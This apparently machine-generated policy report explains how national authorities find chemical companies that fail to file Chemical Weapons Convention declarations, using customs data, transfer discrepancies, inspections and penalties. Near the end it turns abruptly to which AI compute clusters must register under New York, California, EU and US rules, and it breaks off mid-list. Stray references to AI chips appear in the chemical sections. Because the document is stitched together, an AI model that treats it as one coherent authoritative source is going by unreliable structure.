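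With the permits, most of the 220 importers did not have to file a yearly form, but Australia still needed to search for importers who did not know the rule. The survey also gave Australia a list of known importers to contact when the rule changed, which a country that began with permits would not have.

### Public notices in India

India combines direct letters with public notices. NACWC's *Annual Declaration on Anticipated Activities (ADAA) for the year 2026* (2025), a letter from the national authority dated 22 August 2025, told facilities with Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals to file their plans online between 1 and 30 September. It warned that failure to file was a criminal offence and said a public notice would appear in leading newspapers and chemical journals. Mondaq's *Ensuring Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* says India also used newspapers and journals for the 2024 declaration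 on past activities, which also covers traders and producers of discrete organic chemicals.

Chemexcil, an export promotion council that the commerce ministry set up for basic chemicals, cosmetics and dyes, passed the message on to all its members. Its *Notice from the National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention (NACWC)* (2025) went out on 2 September, a day after the filing period opened, with the letter and public notice attached. This is an easy way to reach companies that the authority does not know, and the council is well suited to it because its members include dye exporters. It would not reach a dye maker that sells only within India, unless that company had joined anyway.

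The circular's main text tells facilities "handling" Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals to file and links to the schedules. It gives no examples of products that contain these chemicals, and the thresholds appear only in the attached letter. A company that buys a flame retardant under a trade name could read the circular and reasonably conclude that it did not have to file. Neither NACWC nor Chemexcil reports how many new companies came forward, so the effect of the notices is unknown.

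### Outreach in the United States

The United States published its declaration rules in 1999 and sent its first industry declarations to the OPCW in March 2000. By February 2006, more than 640 plant sites had to declare. The Bureau of Industry and Security's five-year review does not report how many firms the bureau contacted before the first declarations or how many responded, so the US success rate cannot be compared with Australia's.

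The bureau reports that it afterwards helped companies by issuing the 338 determinations, making 81 visits to plant sites to explain the Convention, and offering guidance and online filing. Much of this help reaches companies that already suspect they are covered, since a company has to know about the rules to ask for a determination. The bureau also checked each year whether companies had complied, and in 2006 it planned to extend its authority over undeclared facilities.

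### Why outreach misses companies

Small firms outside the associations don't receive their circulars and may have nobody who follows regulation. Experts at an OPCW (2017) workshop on chemical security reported that people working with chemicals that could be turned into weapons, including in industry, often did not know all the relevant national commitments. A letter from a supplier or safety inspector is likely to work better for small firms than a notice in a chemical journal, because they already deal with the sender.

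Users outside the chemical industry may throw the letter away. A foam maker has little reason to answer a questionnaire headed "chemical producers". The authority is more likely to get a reply if it names the product and its use, for example by asking foam makers which flame retardants they buy. Each industry then needs its own covering letter, but the form can stay the same.

A company that has declared before may stop filing if the only person who knew about the duty leaves. The US bureau notes a similar problem with inspections, where new employees may be unfamiliar with the documents and issues from an earlier one, and it recommends keeping the records in one place. A second contact and a shared email address reduce the risk of missed declarations. If a previous filer does not declare, the authority should telephone the company rather than assume that production has stopped.

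Authorities also lose knowledge, so the OPCW framework recommends a central store of information, handover procedures, and a record of who has attended OPCW training. The technology can also be a weak point. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office reported in 2021–22 that its chemical database and online portal were no longer fit for purpose, and that efforts to replace the database that year had failed. An authority should therefore keep a copy of its candidate list, with the reasons for each exclusion, in a format that does not depend on one system or one official.

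## Check the list against customs and trade data

A company that ignores a survey or answers it wrongly may still appear in customs records. Importers normally have to file customs entries even if they have never heard of the Convention, so the national authority can check those entries for companies that have not submitted declarations.

### From a shipment to a company

A customs entry usually gives a commodity code, a description of the goods, the importer's name, the quantity and the country that sent them. The authority can use these details in five steps:

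1. Select every entry whose code could cover a scheduled chemical.
2. Match each importer's name and registration number against the candidate list and the year's filings.
3. Convert each quantity into the weight of the scheduled chemical, and add up the importer's shipments for the calendar year.
4. Compare the total with what the importer filed.
5. Ask the importer to explain any difference, and to name the customers who bought the chemical.

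The authority should not drop small importers in step 3, because their shipments count towards the national total. It also has to check who was responsible for each import. If a trader or broker arranged the shipment, the OPCW handbook says whoever was legally responsible for the import should declare it. This is normally the trader or broker, not the customer. If both the intermediary and the customer file, the authority will count the same shipment twice.

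Customers' names are most useful for Schedule 2 chemicals. An importer that only resells such a chemical owes no site declaration, but a customer that processes or consumes more than the threshold amount must make one. Consuming a Schedule 3 chemical doesn't create a duty to declare. But a customer that reacts one to make something else may be a large producer of discrete organic chemicals, so the authority has reason to ask what it makes.

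If a company has declared an import that the customs search did not find, the authority should look up the shipment's customs code. The search may have left out that code, and other importers may be using it too.

The OPCW handbook recommends making these checks before the state sends its declaration. India's authority has only two months to make them, so it would help to get most of the year's customs data before the companies file.

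### Customs codes that cover many chemicals

Customs services classify goods using the Harmonized System, a set of codes that the World Customs Organization (WCO) maintains. Governments use the codes mainly for tariffs and trade statistics. A scheduled chemical can share its code with many others, in which case most importers under that code may have nothing to declare.

At first, governments had to solve this problem in their own national codes. The WCO's *Recommendation of the Customs Co-operation Council* (1996), amended in 1999, called for national subheadings for the chemicals that the Convention controls. The 2017 edition of the international codes added subheadings for specific Convention chemicals (WCO, *Amendments to the HS Nomenclature*). It took effect on 1 January 2017 (WCO, *New global HS standard enters into force*, 2017).

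When a chemical has its own customs code, the authority can ask customs for everyone who imported it and get a fairly short list. Australia found its customs statistics unreliable in the late 1990s, but that was long before the 2017 codes, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works now.

Some scheduled chemicals still share a customs code. Code 2922.17 covers both ethyldiethanolamine and methyldiethanolamine, which are separate Schedule 3 chemicals. If 40 tonnes arrive under that code, the authority can't tell whether the country imported 40 tonnes of one, which it must report, or 20 tonnes of each, which it doesn't have to report. Schedule 2 chemicals are even harder to identify by code because some entries cover whole families, and customs could not give every member its own code.

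When several chemicals share a customs code, the authority needs a more exact identifier. The best is usually the CAS registry number, a unique identifier assigned by the Chemical Abstracts Service, though not every scheduled chemical has one. Customs entries do not always include the number, so the authority may have to ask the importer for it or persuade customs to add a field.

Registry numbers can also be wrong. The OPCW handbook gives the example of phosphorus oxychloride (10025-87-3) and sulfur monochloride (10025-67-9), whose numbers share their first five digits. A test can catch most typing errors, because the last digit is calculated from the others. The test multiplies the other digits, from right to left, by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and adds the results. The last digit of the sum should match the last digit of the registry number. For phosphorus oxychloride the sum is 53, so the final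 3 is correct. An online form can run this test automatically, but the test will not detect a valid number copied for the wrong chemical.

### Mixtures and trade names

A mixture often has a different customs code from the pure chemical, and its customs description may give only a trade name. The OPCW handbook cites the Amgard range, in which Amgard 1045 contains Schedule 2 chemicals but Amgard TOF contains no scheduled chemicals. An official who searched customs descriptions for "Amgard" would write to some companies that have nothing to declare, while one who searched only for chemical names would miss the buyers of Amgard 1045.

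The authority therefore needs its own list of trade names, with the composition of each product. It can build the list from suppliers' answers and from declarations that companies have already filed. When one company declares a product, the authority can search the customs data for everyone else who imported it.

Some mixtures also have their own registry number. The OPCW handbook describes a commonly traded flame retardant made of two Schedule 2 part B chemicals. The mixture's number is 170836-68-7, and its components' numbers are 41203-81-0 and 42595-45-9. A search for the components alone would miss entries that give the mixture's number.

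Even when the authority has identified a product, it can't judge the importer's filing without knowing the chemical's concentration. An importer that appears to have missed a declaration may have brought in a mixture too dilute to require one.

### Import permits as a source of data

A country that requires permits for imports can ask for the details that ordinary customs entries lack. In Singapore, the customs service is also the national authority. Singapore Customs' *Offences* explains that companies need a Convention licence for controlled chemicals, and that their import permit applications must include:

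- the licence number
- the customs procedure code
- the national authority's product code
- the purity of the chemical.

These details spare officials much of the investigation. The licence number links the shipment to a known company, the product code can distinguish chemicals that share a customs code, and the purity lets officials calculate the weight that counts under the rules. Licences also set a quantity limit, which companies must apply to increase, so officials can compare a company's shipments with its limit.

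Leaving out any of these details is an offence. Singapore Customs may offer to settle offences for up to S$5,000 each. A company that fails to file periodic reports without reasonable cause can be fined up to S$6,000, and an individual can be imprisoned for up to six months.

The system works less well when an importer does not know that a product is controlled, because the company would not apply for a licence and would leave the fields blank. The missing licence number should alert officials if the chemical has its own customs code, but they may not notice it if the product arrives as a mixture under a general code.

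Australia relies more on reports made after import. Holders of import permits must tell the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office what they imported in the previous calendar year. Permits used to last one year from the date of issue, with up to three renewals, and many expired at a different time of year from the reporting deadline. The office found that more importers reported as required when the report was due at the same time as a permit application or renewal, according to the Minister for Home Affairs' *Explanatory Statement, Customs (Prohibited Imports) Amendment (Chemical Weapons) Regulations 2024* (2024).

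Since 18 December 2024, a permit can last less than a year and cannot be renewed, so the office can make permits expire when reports are due. The statement gives no compliance figures, but the reasoning is convincing, because an importer who needs a new permit has reason to deal with the office on time. Other countries could copy this cheaply.

The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office issued 64 permits for Schedule 2 and 3 imports in 2018–19, up from 28 in the year to June 2000. It does not explain the increase, which could reflect more trade or a better search for importers. The office works with the border force and the national statistics bureau, which can help it find importers who have no permit.

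Companies often request permits for more than they expect to import, to leave a margin for error, so the authority should calculate totals from actual shipments. The company names on the permits are still useful. The OPCW handbook recommends comparing the companies that applied for import or export licences with those that filed declarations, which can reveal both missing traders and double declarations.

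### Transfer discrepancies

The authority can also use other countries' figures. A shipment between two member states should appear in the OPCW's data as an export from one and an import to the other. The OPCW calls a mismatch between the two figures a transfer discrepancy. An importer can mislead its own government by giving customs a false description, but it has less control over what the exporting company tells the other government.

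The OPCW compares the figures every year and writes to both states if the difference for a chemical exceeds the declaration threshold, which is 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical. The letter gives the chemical's registry number, the two countries and the quantity each declared, with a blank if one declared nothing. It does not name companies, because states report only national totals.

Mismatches are common. The OPCW's report on 2024 counts 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between member states in the declarations for 2023. Of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold, 567 (70 per cent) had discrepancies, involving 89 states. In 2025 the OPCW sent discrepancy letters to 44 states through its secure electronic system, according to its *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026), and it may have sent other letters by different routes.

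The 70 per cent figure does not measure how many companies fail to declare. The OPCW does not publish a breakdown of discrepancies by cause, and a single mistake can produce two discrepancies. For example, if an importing state names the wrong chemical, the OPCW will find an import with no matching export and an export with no matching import.

Some of the mismatches used to arise because states defined "import" and "export" differently. They had no agreed definition until 2008, as Johan Rautenbach and Vanya Kumar, writing for the OPCW, explain in the World Trade Organization's *International export regulations and controls*. The agreed definition is the physical movement of a chemical from one state's territory to another's, excluding transit. Under the accompanying voluntary guidelines, the importing state should name the country that dispatched the goods, even if another country produced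 them.

The table shows patterns that can help an authority find the cause of a discrepancy. It draws on the examples and checklists in the OPCW handbook.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Two chemicals, same quantity and countries, each declared by only one state | One state misidentified the chemical | Names, registry numbers and shared customs codes |
| Same chemical and quantity, but different partner countries | One state named the country of origin or invoice | Shipping papers |
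| One figure is 1,000 times the other | Kilograms entered as tonnes, or a comma read as a decimal point | Original company filings |
| One figure is a fixed percentage of the other | One state declared the weight of the whole mixture | Concentration of the product |
| Export in one year, same quantity imported the next | Goods were in transit at the end of the year | The previous year's letter |
| Importing state's figure is too high, with two filings for similar amounts | Trader and customer both declared | Who was legally responsible for the import |
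| Only the other state declared the trade | Missed shipment or a company that did not file | Customs entries, permits and past traders |

World trade figures can also reveal errors. The handbook puts annual trade in all Schedule 3 chemicals at around 300,000 tonnes, while the declarations for 2023 put it at about 569,000. By either figure, a state that declares 60,000 tonnes of one chemical from one country has probably confused its units.

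### Use a discrepancy to find a company

If none of the innocent causes fits, the authority should look for a company that has not filed. It already knows the chemical, the approximate quantity and the country, which may be enough for customs officers to find the shipment. It can then ask everyone who trades in the chemical to recheck their figures. The OPCW handbook advises including companies that recently traded in the chemical but did not declare this year.

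The other state's authority may know which company received the goods. Some countries' confidentiality laws prevent officials from naming it, but they may still be able to give an approximate arrival date, the port or the means of transport. Some authorities are willing to ask their own exporter to contact its customer, who can then contact the authority in the customer's country. That way, neither government has to disclose a company's data to the other.

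If the search still fails, the handbook suggests holding seminars for traders or asking industry associations for likely users of the chemical. The authority should also record what it tried. A similar discrepancy every year is more likely to come from a regular trade that the authority has missed than from a single lost shipment.

Discrepancies can also reveal trade that customs records miss. Suppose one state reports sending 60 tonnes to a country, another reports receiving 60 tonnes from it, and the country has declared neither. A trader may be moving the chemical through a port or free zone, where it may never pass through customs. Under the 2008 guidelines, such movements still count as imports and exports unless the goods were only in transit.

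The method has several gaps. The OPCW can compare the figures only after states have filed them, so a letter about a difference will arrive long after the shipment, and the OPCW will not write about differences below the threshold. It also has nothing to compare if both states miss the trade, or if one of them is not a member of the Convention. For 2023, seven members declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-members.

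Some members also file nothing. In 2024, 102 states submitted declarations on past activities, but the declarations for 2023 showed 124 member states taking part in Schedule 3 trade. So at least 22 of the 124 seem to appear only because their trading partners reported them. Some may have traded too little to owe a declaration, but their authorities could use the partners' figures to start a search.

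### Train customs officers

All of these checks depend on customs officers recording the right chemical. The OPCW and the WCO signed a cooperation agreement in January 2017 and have since run joint training courses, according to Rautenbach and Kumar. National authorities also discussed the role of customs at a November 2024 meeting with 200 participants from 128 states (OPCW, 2025). Neither source covers whether training has reduced errors or led to declarations from new companies.

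An authority with little time for training should start with the chemicals that companies trade most. The OPCW publishes a list of the most traded scheduled chemicals, and the authority can add the customs codes and trade names common in its country. Officers should also know which entries are implausible. Chloropicrin, a fumigant, is the only one of the four toxic chemicals in Schedule 3 part A that companies regularly trade in declarable amounts. A large import of phosgene, another of the four, is more likely to be a coding error, but an officer should still ask the importer.

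### A worked example

The companies and figures in this example are invented. Customs records show that a country imported 50 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical used in cosmetics and cement, in one year. To reach that figure, the authority has already excluded mixtures containing 30 per cent or less of the chemical and, for the rest, counted only the chemical's weight. Companies' filings account for only 32 tonnes, so 18 tonnes are unaccounted for.

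| Importer | Customs records (tonnes) | Company's filing (tonnes) | Gap (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, chemical distributor | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| B, cement additive maker | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| C, cosmetics maker | 11 | None | 11 |
| D, general trader | 7 | None | 7 |
| Total | 50 | 32 | 18 |

The authority writes to C and D. C has never heard of the Convention and was not on the candidate list, which covered only chemical companies. D filed in earlier years, but the employee who filed has left. Both confirm the customs figures, and the authority corrects the national total to 50 tonnes.

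It also asks D who its customers are. One of them uses triethanolamine to make 240 tonnes of other organic chemicals a year. This exceeds the 200-tonne threshold for discrete organic chemicals, so the customer owes a site declaration, which it has never filed. Neither C nor D owes a site declaration for importing, so asking about customers leads to the most important discovery.

The OPCW would not have sent a letter about this gap. Even if all 50 tonnes had come from one country, and that country had declared them correctly, the difference between 50 and 32 tonnes is only 18, below the 30-tonne trigger. The authority found the two companies only because it checked its own customs records.

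It also had to compare the figures company by company. If B had mistakenly filed 30 tonnes instead of 12, the filings would have added up to 50 and the totals would have matched, even though two importers had filed nothing.

### What trade data cannot find

Import and export records work best for goods that have to cross a border, as AI chips do for most countries. They will not reveal a plant that makes an unlisted organic chemical from local materials and sells it domestically, even though the plant may owe a declaration for its production.

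Customs data has a serious limit, because most declarable sites make unlisted chemicals. The OPCW counted 5,502 declarable facilities in member states at the end of 2024, and 4,617 of them (84 per cent) were in the category for discrete organic chemicals. Some of these plants import materials or export products, but searching customs records by the codes for ordinary organic chemicals would produce a very long list and would not show how much each plant makes. To find plants that sell only domestically, the authority has to rely on business registers, environmental permits and its own survey, and then visit the doubtful sites.

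## Visit doubtful sites and penalise companies that do not file

Surveys and customs data leave the authority unsure whether some sites owe declarations. Some companies never reply, some give answers that conflict with their import records, and some describe their processes too vaguely for a chemist to classify. A phone call or a second form will settle most of these cases, but some need a visit.

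### From suspicion to filing

The authority can take the following steps, and stop as soon as the company shows that it owes nothing.

1. Write to the company. The letter should state the chemical, the year and the evidence, and ask for figures by a set date. If the company does not answer, send a formal notice.
2. Offer an advisory visit, in which an official and a chemist go through the plant's products with its manager.
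3. Inspect formally if the company refuses the visit or its answers do not fit the evidence. Inspectors ask for consent first, and apply for a warrant if the company refuses.
4. Obtain a back-dated declaration for each year that the company missed.
5. Amend the national declaration by adding the site, correcting the national totals and sending the changes to the OPCW.
6. Decide whether to seek a penalty.

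If the authority suspects concealment, it should skip the first two steps and apply for a warrant, because a letter gives the company time to move stock or destroy records.

National authorities already make advisory visits, but mainly to companies they know about. The UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* says officials visit all newly declared Schedule 2 sites, and Schedule 3 sites above the 200-tonne inspection threshold, to explain declarations, inspections and the company's legal duties. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to the Congress for Fiscal Year 2011* records three site assistance visits that year, all at companies' request. Such a visit would also suit a doubtful site, but the authority would have to propose it, since a company that doesn't know the rules won't ask for one.

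Back-dated declarations need a legal basis too. In the UK, a notice under section 22 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* can cover events before the Act or the Convention took effect, so a company can't refuse just because the figures are old. The authority should ask for every missing year, so that it can correct past national totals. The older figures may also explain a transfer discrepancy that it never resolved.

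### What an inspector checks

Inspectors at a declared site compare the plant with its declaration, but at an undeclared site they have to work out a figure from the company's records and check it against what they can see.

Production records are the best starting point, especially the batch logs that operators fill in as they work. These logs show what the plant made, how much and in which vessel. Operators keep them to run the plant, so the logs are usually more reliable for this purpose than a summary from head office.

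For a chemical that the company buys, inspectors can calculate how much it used:

amount used = opening stock + purchases − closing stock − resales − disposals

Suppose a foam maker says it uses less than a tonne a year of dimethyl methylphosphonate, a Schedule 2 flame retardant. It began the year with 0.3 tonnes, bought 2.4, resold 0.4, sent 0.1 to a waste contractor and had 0.5 left at the end. It therefore blended 1.7 tonnes into foam and owes a declaration. Inspectors should check the purchases against suppliers' invoices and the closing stock against the drums in the warehouse. They also need figures for the two years before, because the Schedule 2 rule covers three years.

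Inspectors can tell from the equipment whether a site synthesises chemicals or only blends them, and can estimate the most it could have made. A reactor that produces 4 tonnes every two days could make about 730 tonnes a year. If the company reports only 150 tonnes, the reactor must have stood idle for most of the year, and the batch logs and energy bills should show this.

Waste is a further check, partly because the contractor who removes it keeps separate records. If a process leaves 0.2 tonnes of salt for every tonne of product, and the contractor collected 50 tonnes of salt, the plant made about 250 tonnes of product. That is above the 200-tonne threshold for discrete organic chemicals, even if the plant's own production records show less.

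Inspectors can take samples to identify a chemical, but samples can't show how many tonnes of it the plant made last year. Records therefore matter more for most threshold questions. Sampling is more useful when the company denies having a chemical, or when nobody on site knows what a trade-name product contains.

The UK's escort teams for OPCW inspections are a good model for a national team that visits doubtful sites. According to the UK National Authority, they usually have two officials and a technical adviser from the government's defence laboratory. An official can deal with the law and the paperwork while the adviser examines the process.

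### Powers of entry

Many inspection laws exist to let OPCW inspectors in. A national authority may need a different power to visit a company that has declared nothing.

Under section 25 of the UK's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, the minister can authorise OPCW inspectors to enter a specified area. Police may use reasonable force to help them, and no court can hear a challenge to the authorisation until the inspection is over. But section 25 lets British officials enter only as escorts.

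They can search an undeclared site themselves with a warrant under section 29 of the same Act. A justice of the peace can issue the warrant if there are reasonable grounds to suspect an offence under the Act on the premises, or to expect evidence of one there. The warrant allows entry by force within a month. Ignoring a section 22 notice is an offence, so an unanswered notice can help justify a warrant.

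Ireland's *Chemical Weapons Act, 1997* (Irish Statute Book) makes entry simpler for the authority. Officers need consent or a warrant to enter a private dwelling. If someone prevents them from entering any other place, they can ask the District Court for a warrant, which implies that they can normally enter business premises without one. They can also bring a police officer.

In South Africa, a code of conduct on acts.co.za requires anyone involved in controlled activities to cooperate with inspectors, give them access to any process on the premises, hand over documents and data, and explain the records. The duty to explain is valuable because an outsider may not understand a plant's product codes.

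| Country | Power | Does it reach undeclared sites? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, section 25 | The minister authorises an OPCW inspection | Only for a challenge inspection; routine inspections are for declared sites |
| United Kingdom, section 29 | A warrant on suspicion of an offence | Yes |
| Ireland | Entry by an authorised officer, with a warrant if someone prevents it | Apparently yes |
| South Africa | Anyone in controlled activities must give inspectors access | Yes, if the activity is controlled |
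| Australia | A challenge inspection with consent or a warrant | Yes, but only after another state's request |
| United States | Access for on-site inspections; the Commerce Department can obtain warrants | Unclear for national visits |

The Australian entry comes from a guide in the Commonwealth iLibrary and covers only challenge inspections. The US entry comes from the Commerce Department's rules, as reproduced in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. In 2006, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security planned to extend its authority over undeclared facilities, which suggests that its powers over them were weak at the time.

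Under South Africa's rule, a company that denies handling controlled chemicals can argue that it has no duty to let inspectors in, even though the visit is meant to establish whether it handles them. A warrant based on suspicion avoids this argument, but the authority needs evidence to get one. The safest law would let officials enter any business premises where they reasonably expect to find relevant chemicals or records, and let them seek a warrant if the company refuses.

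### What the OPCW can add

Other governments may know about a site that the national authority has missed. Under Article IX of the Convention, a state that doubts another's compliance can ask it for clarification, and the other state has ten days to answer. The requesting state can also ask the OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, to obtain the answer. An authority that receives such a request should check the site as well as draft a reply.

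In March 2026 Adedeji Ebo, a United Nations official, told the Security Council that more than a hundred undeclared sites may have been involved in the former Syrian government's chemical weapons activities (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). With the new government's cooperation, the OPCW was working to establish the programme's full extent and planned to visit every site. These sites belonged to a state weapons programme, so their number is a poor guide to how many companies fail to file.

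Routine OPCW inspections can find undeclared activity at a declared site. The UK National Authority tells companies that inspectors generally check that no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals are present. It also advises companies to mention any other scheduled chemicals on site in their opening briefing, even those unrelated to the inspection. A plant that declared only discrete organic chemicals might then reveal that it also uses a Schedule 2 chemical.

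Such discoveries are likely to be rare. An inspection of an organic chemical plant lasts up to 24 hours, and the company gets at least 120 hours' notice. The UK had only three of these inspections in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero.

A challenge inspection can also cover undeclared sites, but another member with a concern about compliance must request it. The Executive Council can stop it within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. The inspected state gets only 12 hours' notice, and a larger team works around the clock for up to 84 hours.

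No challenge inspection has taken place, according to the UK guide. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no state requested one between 1997 and July 2025. The UK and some other members have held practice inspections with the OPCW.

States have instead asked the OPCW for other kinds of mission, including in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia and Ukraine. In early 2026, for example, OPCW staff visited a Syrian site with undeclared items that might count as chemical weapons. They arranged the visit with the government after both sides postponed it in 2025 because the site was not secure (OPCW, 2026).

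Many states are also unprepared for a challenge inspection. At the end of May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW which airports or other entry points its inspectors should use, and 107 had no record on file of which radio frequencies the inspectors could use. Twelve hours' notice would leave little time to arrange either.

Even if states were ready, a challenge inspection would be a poor way to find companies that do not file. It amounts to one government accusing another of breaking the treaty, which is out of proportion to a foam maker's failure to file a declaration.

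### The Geomet case

The US government has published one penalty case under its chemical weapons regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's public index, *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations Violations*, lists only Geomet Technologies, with an order dated 24 March 2011. The bureau has continued to update the wider index, where its list of antiboycott cases runs to May 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security summarised the case in its 2011 report. It charged Geomet with eight violations, five for failing to submit reports and three for failing to keep records. According to the charges, the company had willfully failed to declare:

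- storage of a Schedule 1 part A chemical
- production and consumption of a Schedule 1 part B chemical
- consumption of a Schedule 2 part B chemical.

The missing records concerned the Schedule 1 chemicals. Geomet settled with the Commerce and State Departments for $35,000.

That penalty was close to the maximum. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 719*, the enforcement section of the regulations, caps the civil penalty at $5,000 for each report or record, so eight violations could have cost at most $40,000. The low cap, more than leniency, explains the small sum. In the same year, the metals company A.M. Castle paid the bureau $775,000 for 65 unlicensed exports of aluminium alloy, about $12,000 per violation.

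The bureau's summary omits the quantities involved and how the violations were discovered. One of the charges refers to "declared consumption" of a Schedule 1 chemical, so Geomet had apparently declared some of its activity. The case therefore shows that the United States will penalise a company for failing to declare some of its activity, but it is weaker evidence that US officials can find a company that has never filed anything.

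The procedure favours settlement. After an investigation, the bureau can send the company a letter with draft charges and a proposed penalty, and give it time to negotiate. If the two sides do not settle, the State Department can issue formal charges, and the company has 15 business days to request a hearing. If it does not request one, the penalty becomes final and the company cannot appeal.

US law penalises refusing an inspection more heavily than failing to file. A company that willfully refuses an authorised inspection faces a penalty of up to $25,000, and each further day counts as a new violation, so ten days of refusal could cost $250,000. *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* (GovInfo) also allows a court to order a company to file. For an authority that mainly wants the data, such an order may be more useful than a $5,000 penalty.

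### Settlements in Singapore

Singapore can settle many violations without a trial, for up to S$5,000 per offence. Singapore Customs lists failure to submit the annual declaration of past activities as a common offence.

For a company that has not filed periodic reports, the highest settlement is not much lower than the S$6,000 maximum fine, so the main benefit of settling is avoiding a conviction and a possible prison term. A company that has operated without a licence has more to gain from settling because the maximum penalties are higher. For chemicals outside Schedule 1, including discrete organic chemicals, the maximum is a S$10,000 fine, two years in prison, or both. For Schedule 1 chemicals, it is a S$100,000 fine, ten years in prison, or both.

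Settlements are quick and spare the authority from proving its case in court, but other companies learn nothing from an unpublished settlement. Singapore Customs does not say on its offences page how many settlements it has made, so it is hard to judge whether the threat of a penalty works.

The UK's record is no more informative, because the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero mentions no prosecutions or penalties in its report for 2025.

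### Leniency for late filers

Heavy penalties can discourage late filers from coming forward. Suppose a company that missed a declaration expects a $5,000 penalty for admitting it, and thinks the authority has a 2 per cent chance of finding out each year. Staying silent then has an expected cost of $100 a year. Raising the penalty does not help if it applies equally to companies that confess. The authority can make confessing more attractive by waiving the penalty for companies that do, or by becoming more likely to find those that don't.

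But if late filing is never penalised, a company can wait until the authority writes to it, and companies that file on time bear a burden that others avoid.

The best compromise is to make the penalty depend on whether the company or the authority acts first. A company that comes forward before the authority contacts it should pay nothing for a first omission, provided it files declarations for all the missing years. One that files only after a formal notice has expired should pay a modest fixed penalty. The authority should prosecute only for false answers, destroyed records and repeated refusals.

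The US rules allow this approach. When setting a penalty, the judge must consider the company's culpability, its previous violations, its ability to pay and whether it has an internal compliance programme, according to GovInfo. A company that found its mistake through an internal check would have a good case for a lower penalty.

A new authority could also begin with an amnesty of perhaps six months and announce it in the same letter as its first survey. It should set a firm end date, because companies that expect another amnesty have a reason to delay filing.

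### Why there are so few cases

A low number of penalties could mean that nearly every company files, or that the authority rarely finds those that don't. The number of cases depends on three things:

expected cases = non-declarers × share found × share of those penalised

The number of penalties alone doesn't show how many companies fail to declare or what share of them a country finds. A country with 20 non-declarers that finds half of them and penalises one in ten of those can expect one penalty. So can a country with 1,000 non-declarers that finds 1 per cent of them and penalises one in ten of those.

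The United States probably penalises only a small share of the companies that fail to file. The regulations punish only willful failures, so a company that had never heard of the Convention would normally avoid a penalty once it filed. Regulators can also issue warnings, which do not appear in a list of orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued 227 warning letters and completed 47 administrative cases in fiscal year 2011 across all its work, which is mostly on export controls. It does not report whether any of the letters concerned chemical declarations. It received declarations and reports from 569 facilities and trading companies that year, but does not report how many others should have filed.

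All five OPCW inspections in the UK in 2025 ended without unresolved issues, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. But they took place at sites the government already knew about, so they do not show whether other sites went undeclared.

The authority's own search would provide better evidence. The authority could publish how many companies it queried, how many sites it visited, and how many companies filed late for the first time, including how it found each one. It could also visit a random sample of the sites that claimed to owe nothing. If it checked 60 of these sites thoroughly and every claim was correct, it could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of such claims were wrong. If it found several companies that should have filed, it would know that a lack of penalties did not show good compliance.

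## Decide which AI compute clusters must register

A regulator can't look for unregistered clusters until the law defines which ones have to register. Groups of networked AI chips range from a few dozen chips in a university basement to several hundred thousand on a purpose-built campus. The law therefore needs to set a size threshold, specify who must file, and set a date after which an operator who hasn't filed is late.

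The table compares the main rules as of December 2026. Most apply to companies that develop AI models, not to the clusters those companies use. An "operation" is a single calculation, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

| Rule | Who files | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Large AI developers | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and revenue above $500 million | Registration due by 1 January 2027 |
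| California's SB 53 | AI developers | The same | In force, with no register |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | A model trained with more than 10^25 operations | In force |
| US Commerce Department proposal | Owners of clusters, and AI developers | A cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or a training run above 10^26 operations | Never adopted |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data-centre operators | 500 kW of computing equipment | In force |

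### Duties on AI developers

New York's register opened on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The revenue test covers the previous calendar year and includes a company's affiliates. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher.

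Neither the law nor the state's announcement lists the companies that must register, so the regulator has to identify them itself. This should be fairly easy at first, because few companies have both enough revenue and a model large enough to qualify. The state's financial regulator has broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

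The register will still miss some companies that own or use large clusters. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales falls below the revenue threshold, so it would not have to register. It would still have to publish reports on its models and report serious incidents, because those duties apply to all developers of such models, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. A cloud company that rents out a huge cluster and trains no large model of its own has none of these duties. Accredited universities are also exempt, according to 張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, a Chinese-language news report.

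California's law requires the same safety frameworks and model reports as New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but it does not require developers to register.

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the Act's test for the most capable models, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The notification concerns the model, which the developer could have trained on rented chips in another country. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes the Act as setting rules for AI "without addressing computing".

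### The US proposal on clusters

The closest the United States came to a cluster register was a proposal in September 2024 from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the same office that handles US chemical declarations. Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), a cluster would have counted if it met two conditions:

- Links of more than 300 gigabits per second connected its machines, either directly or through other machines.
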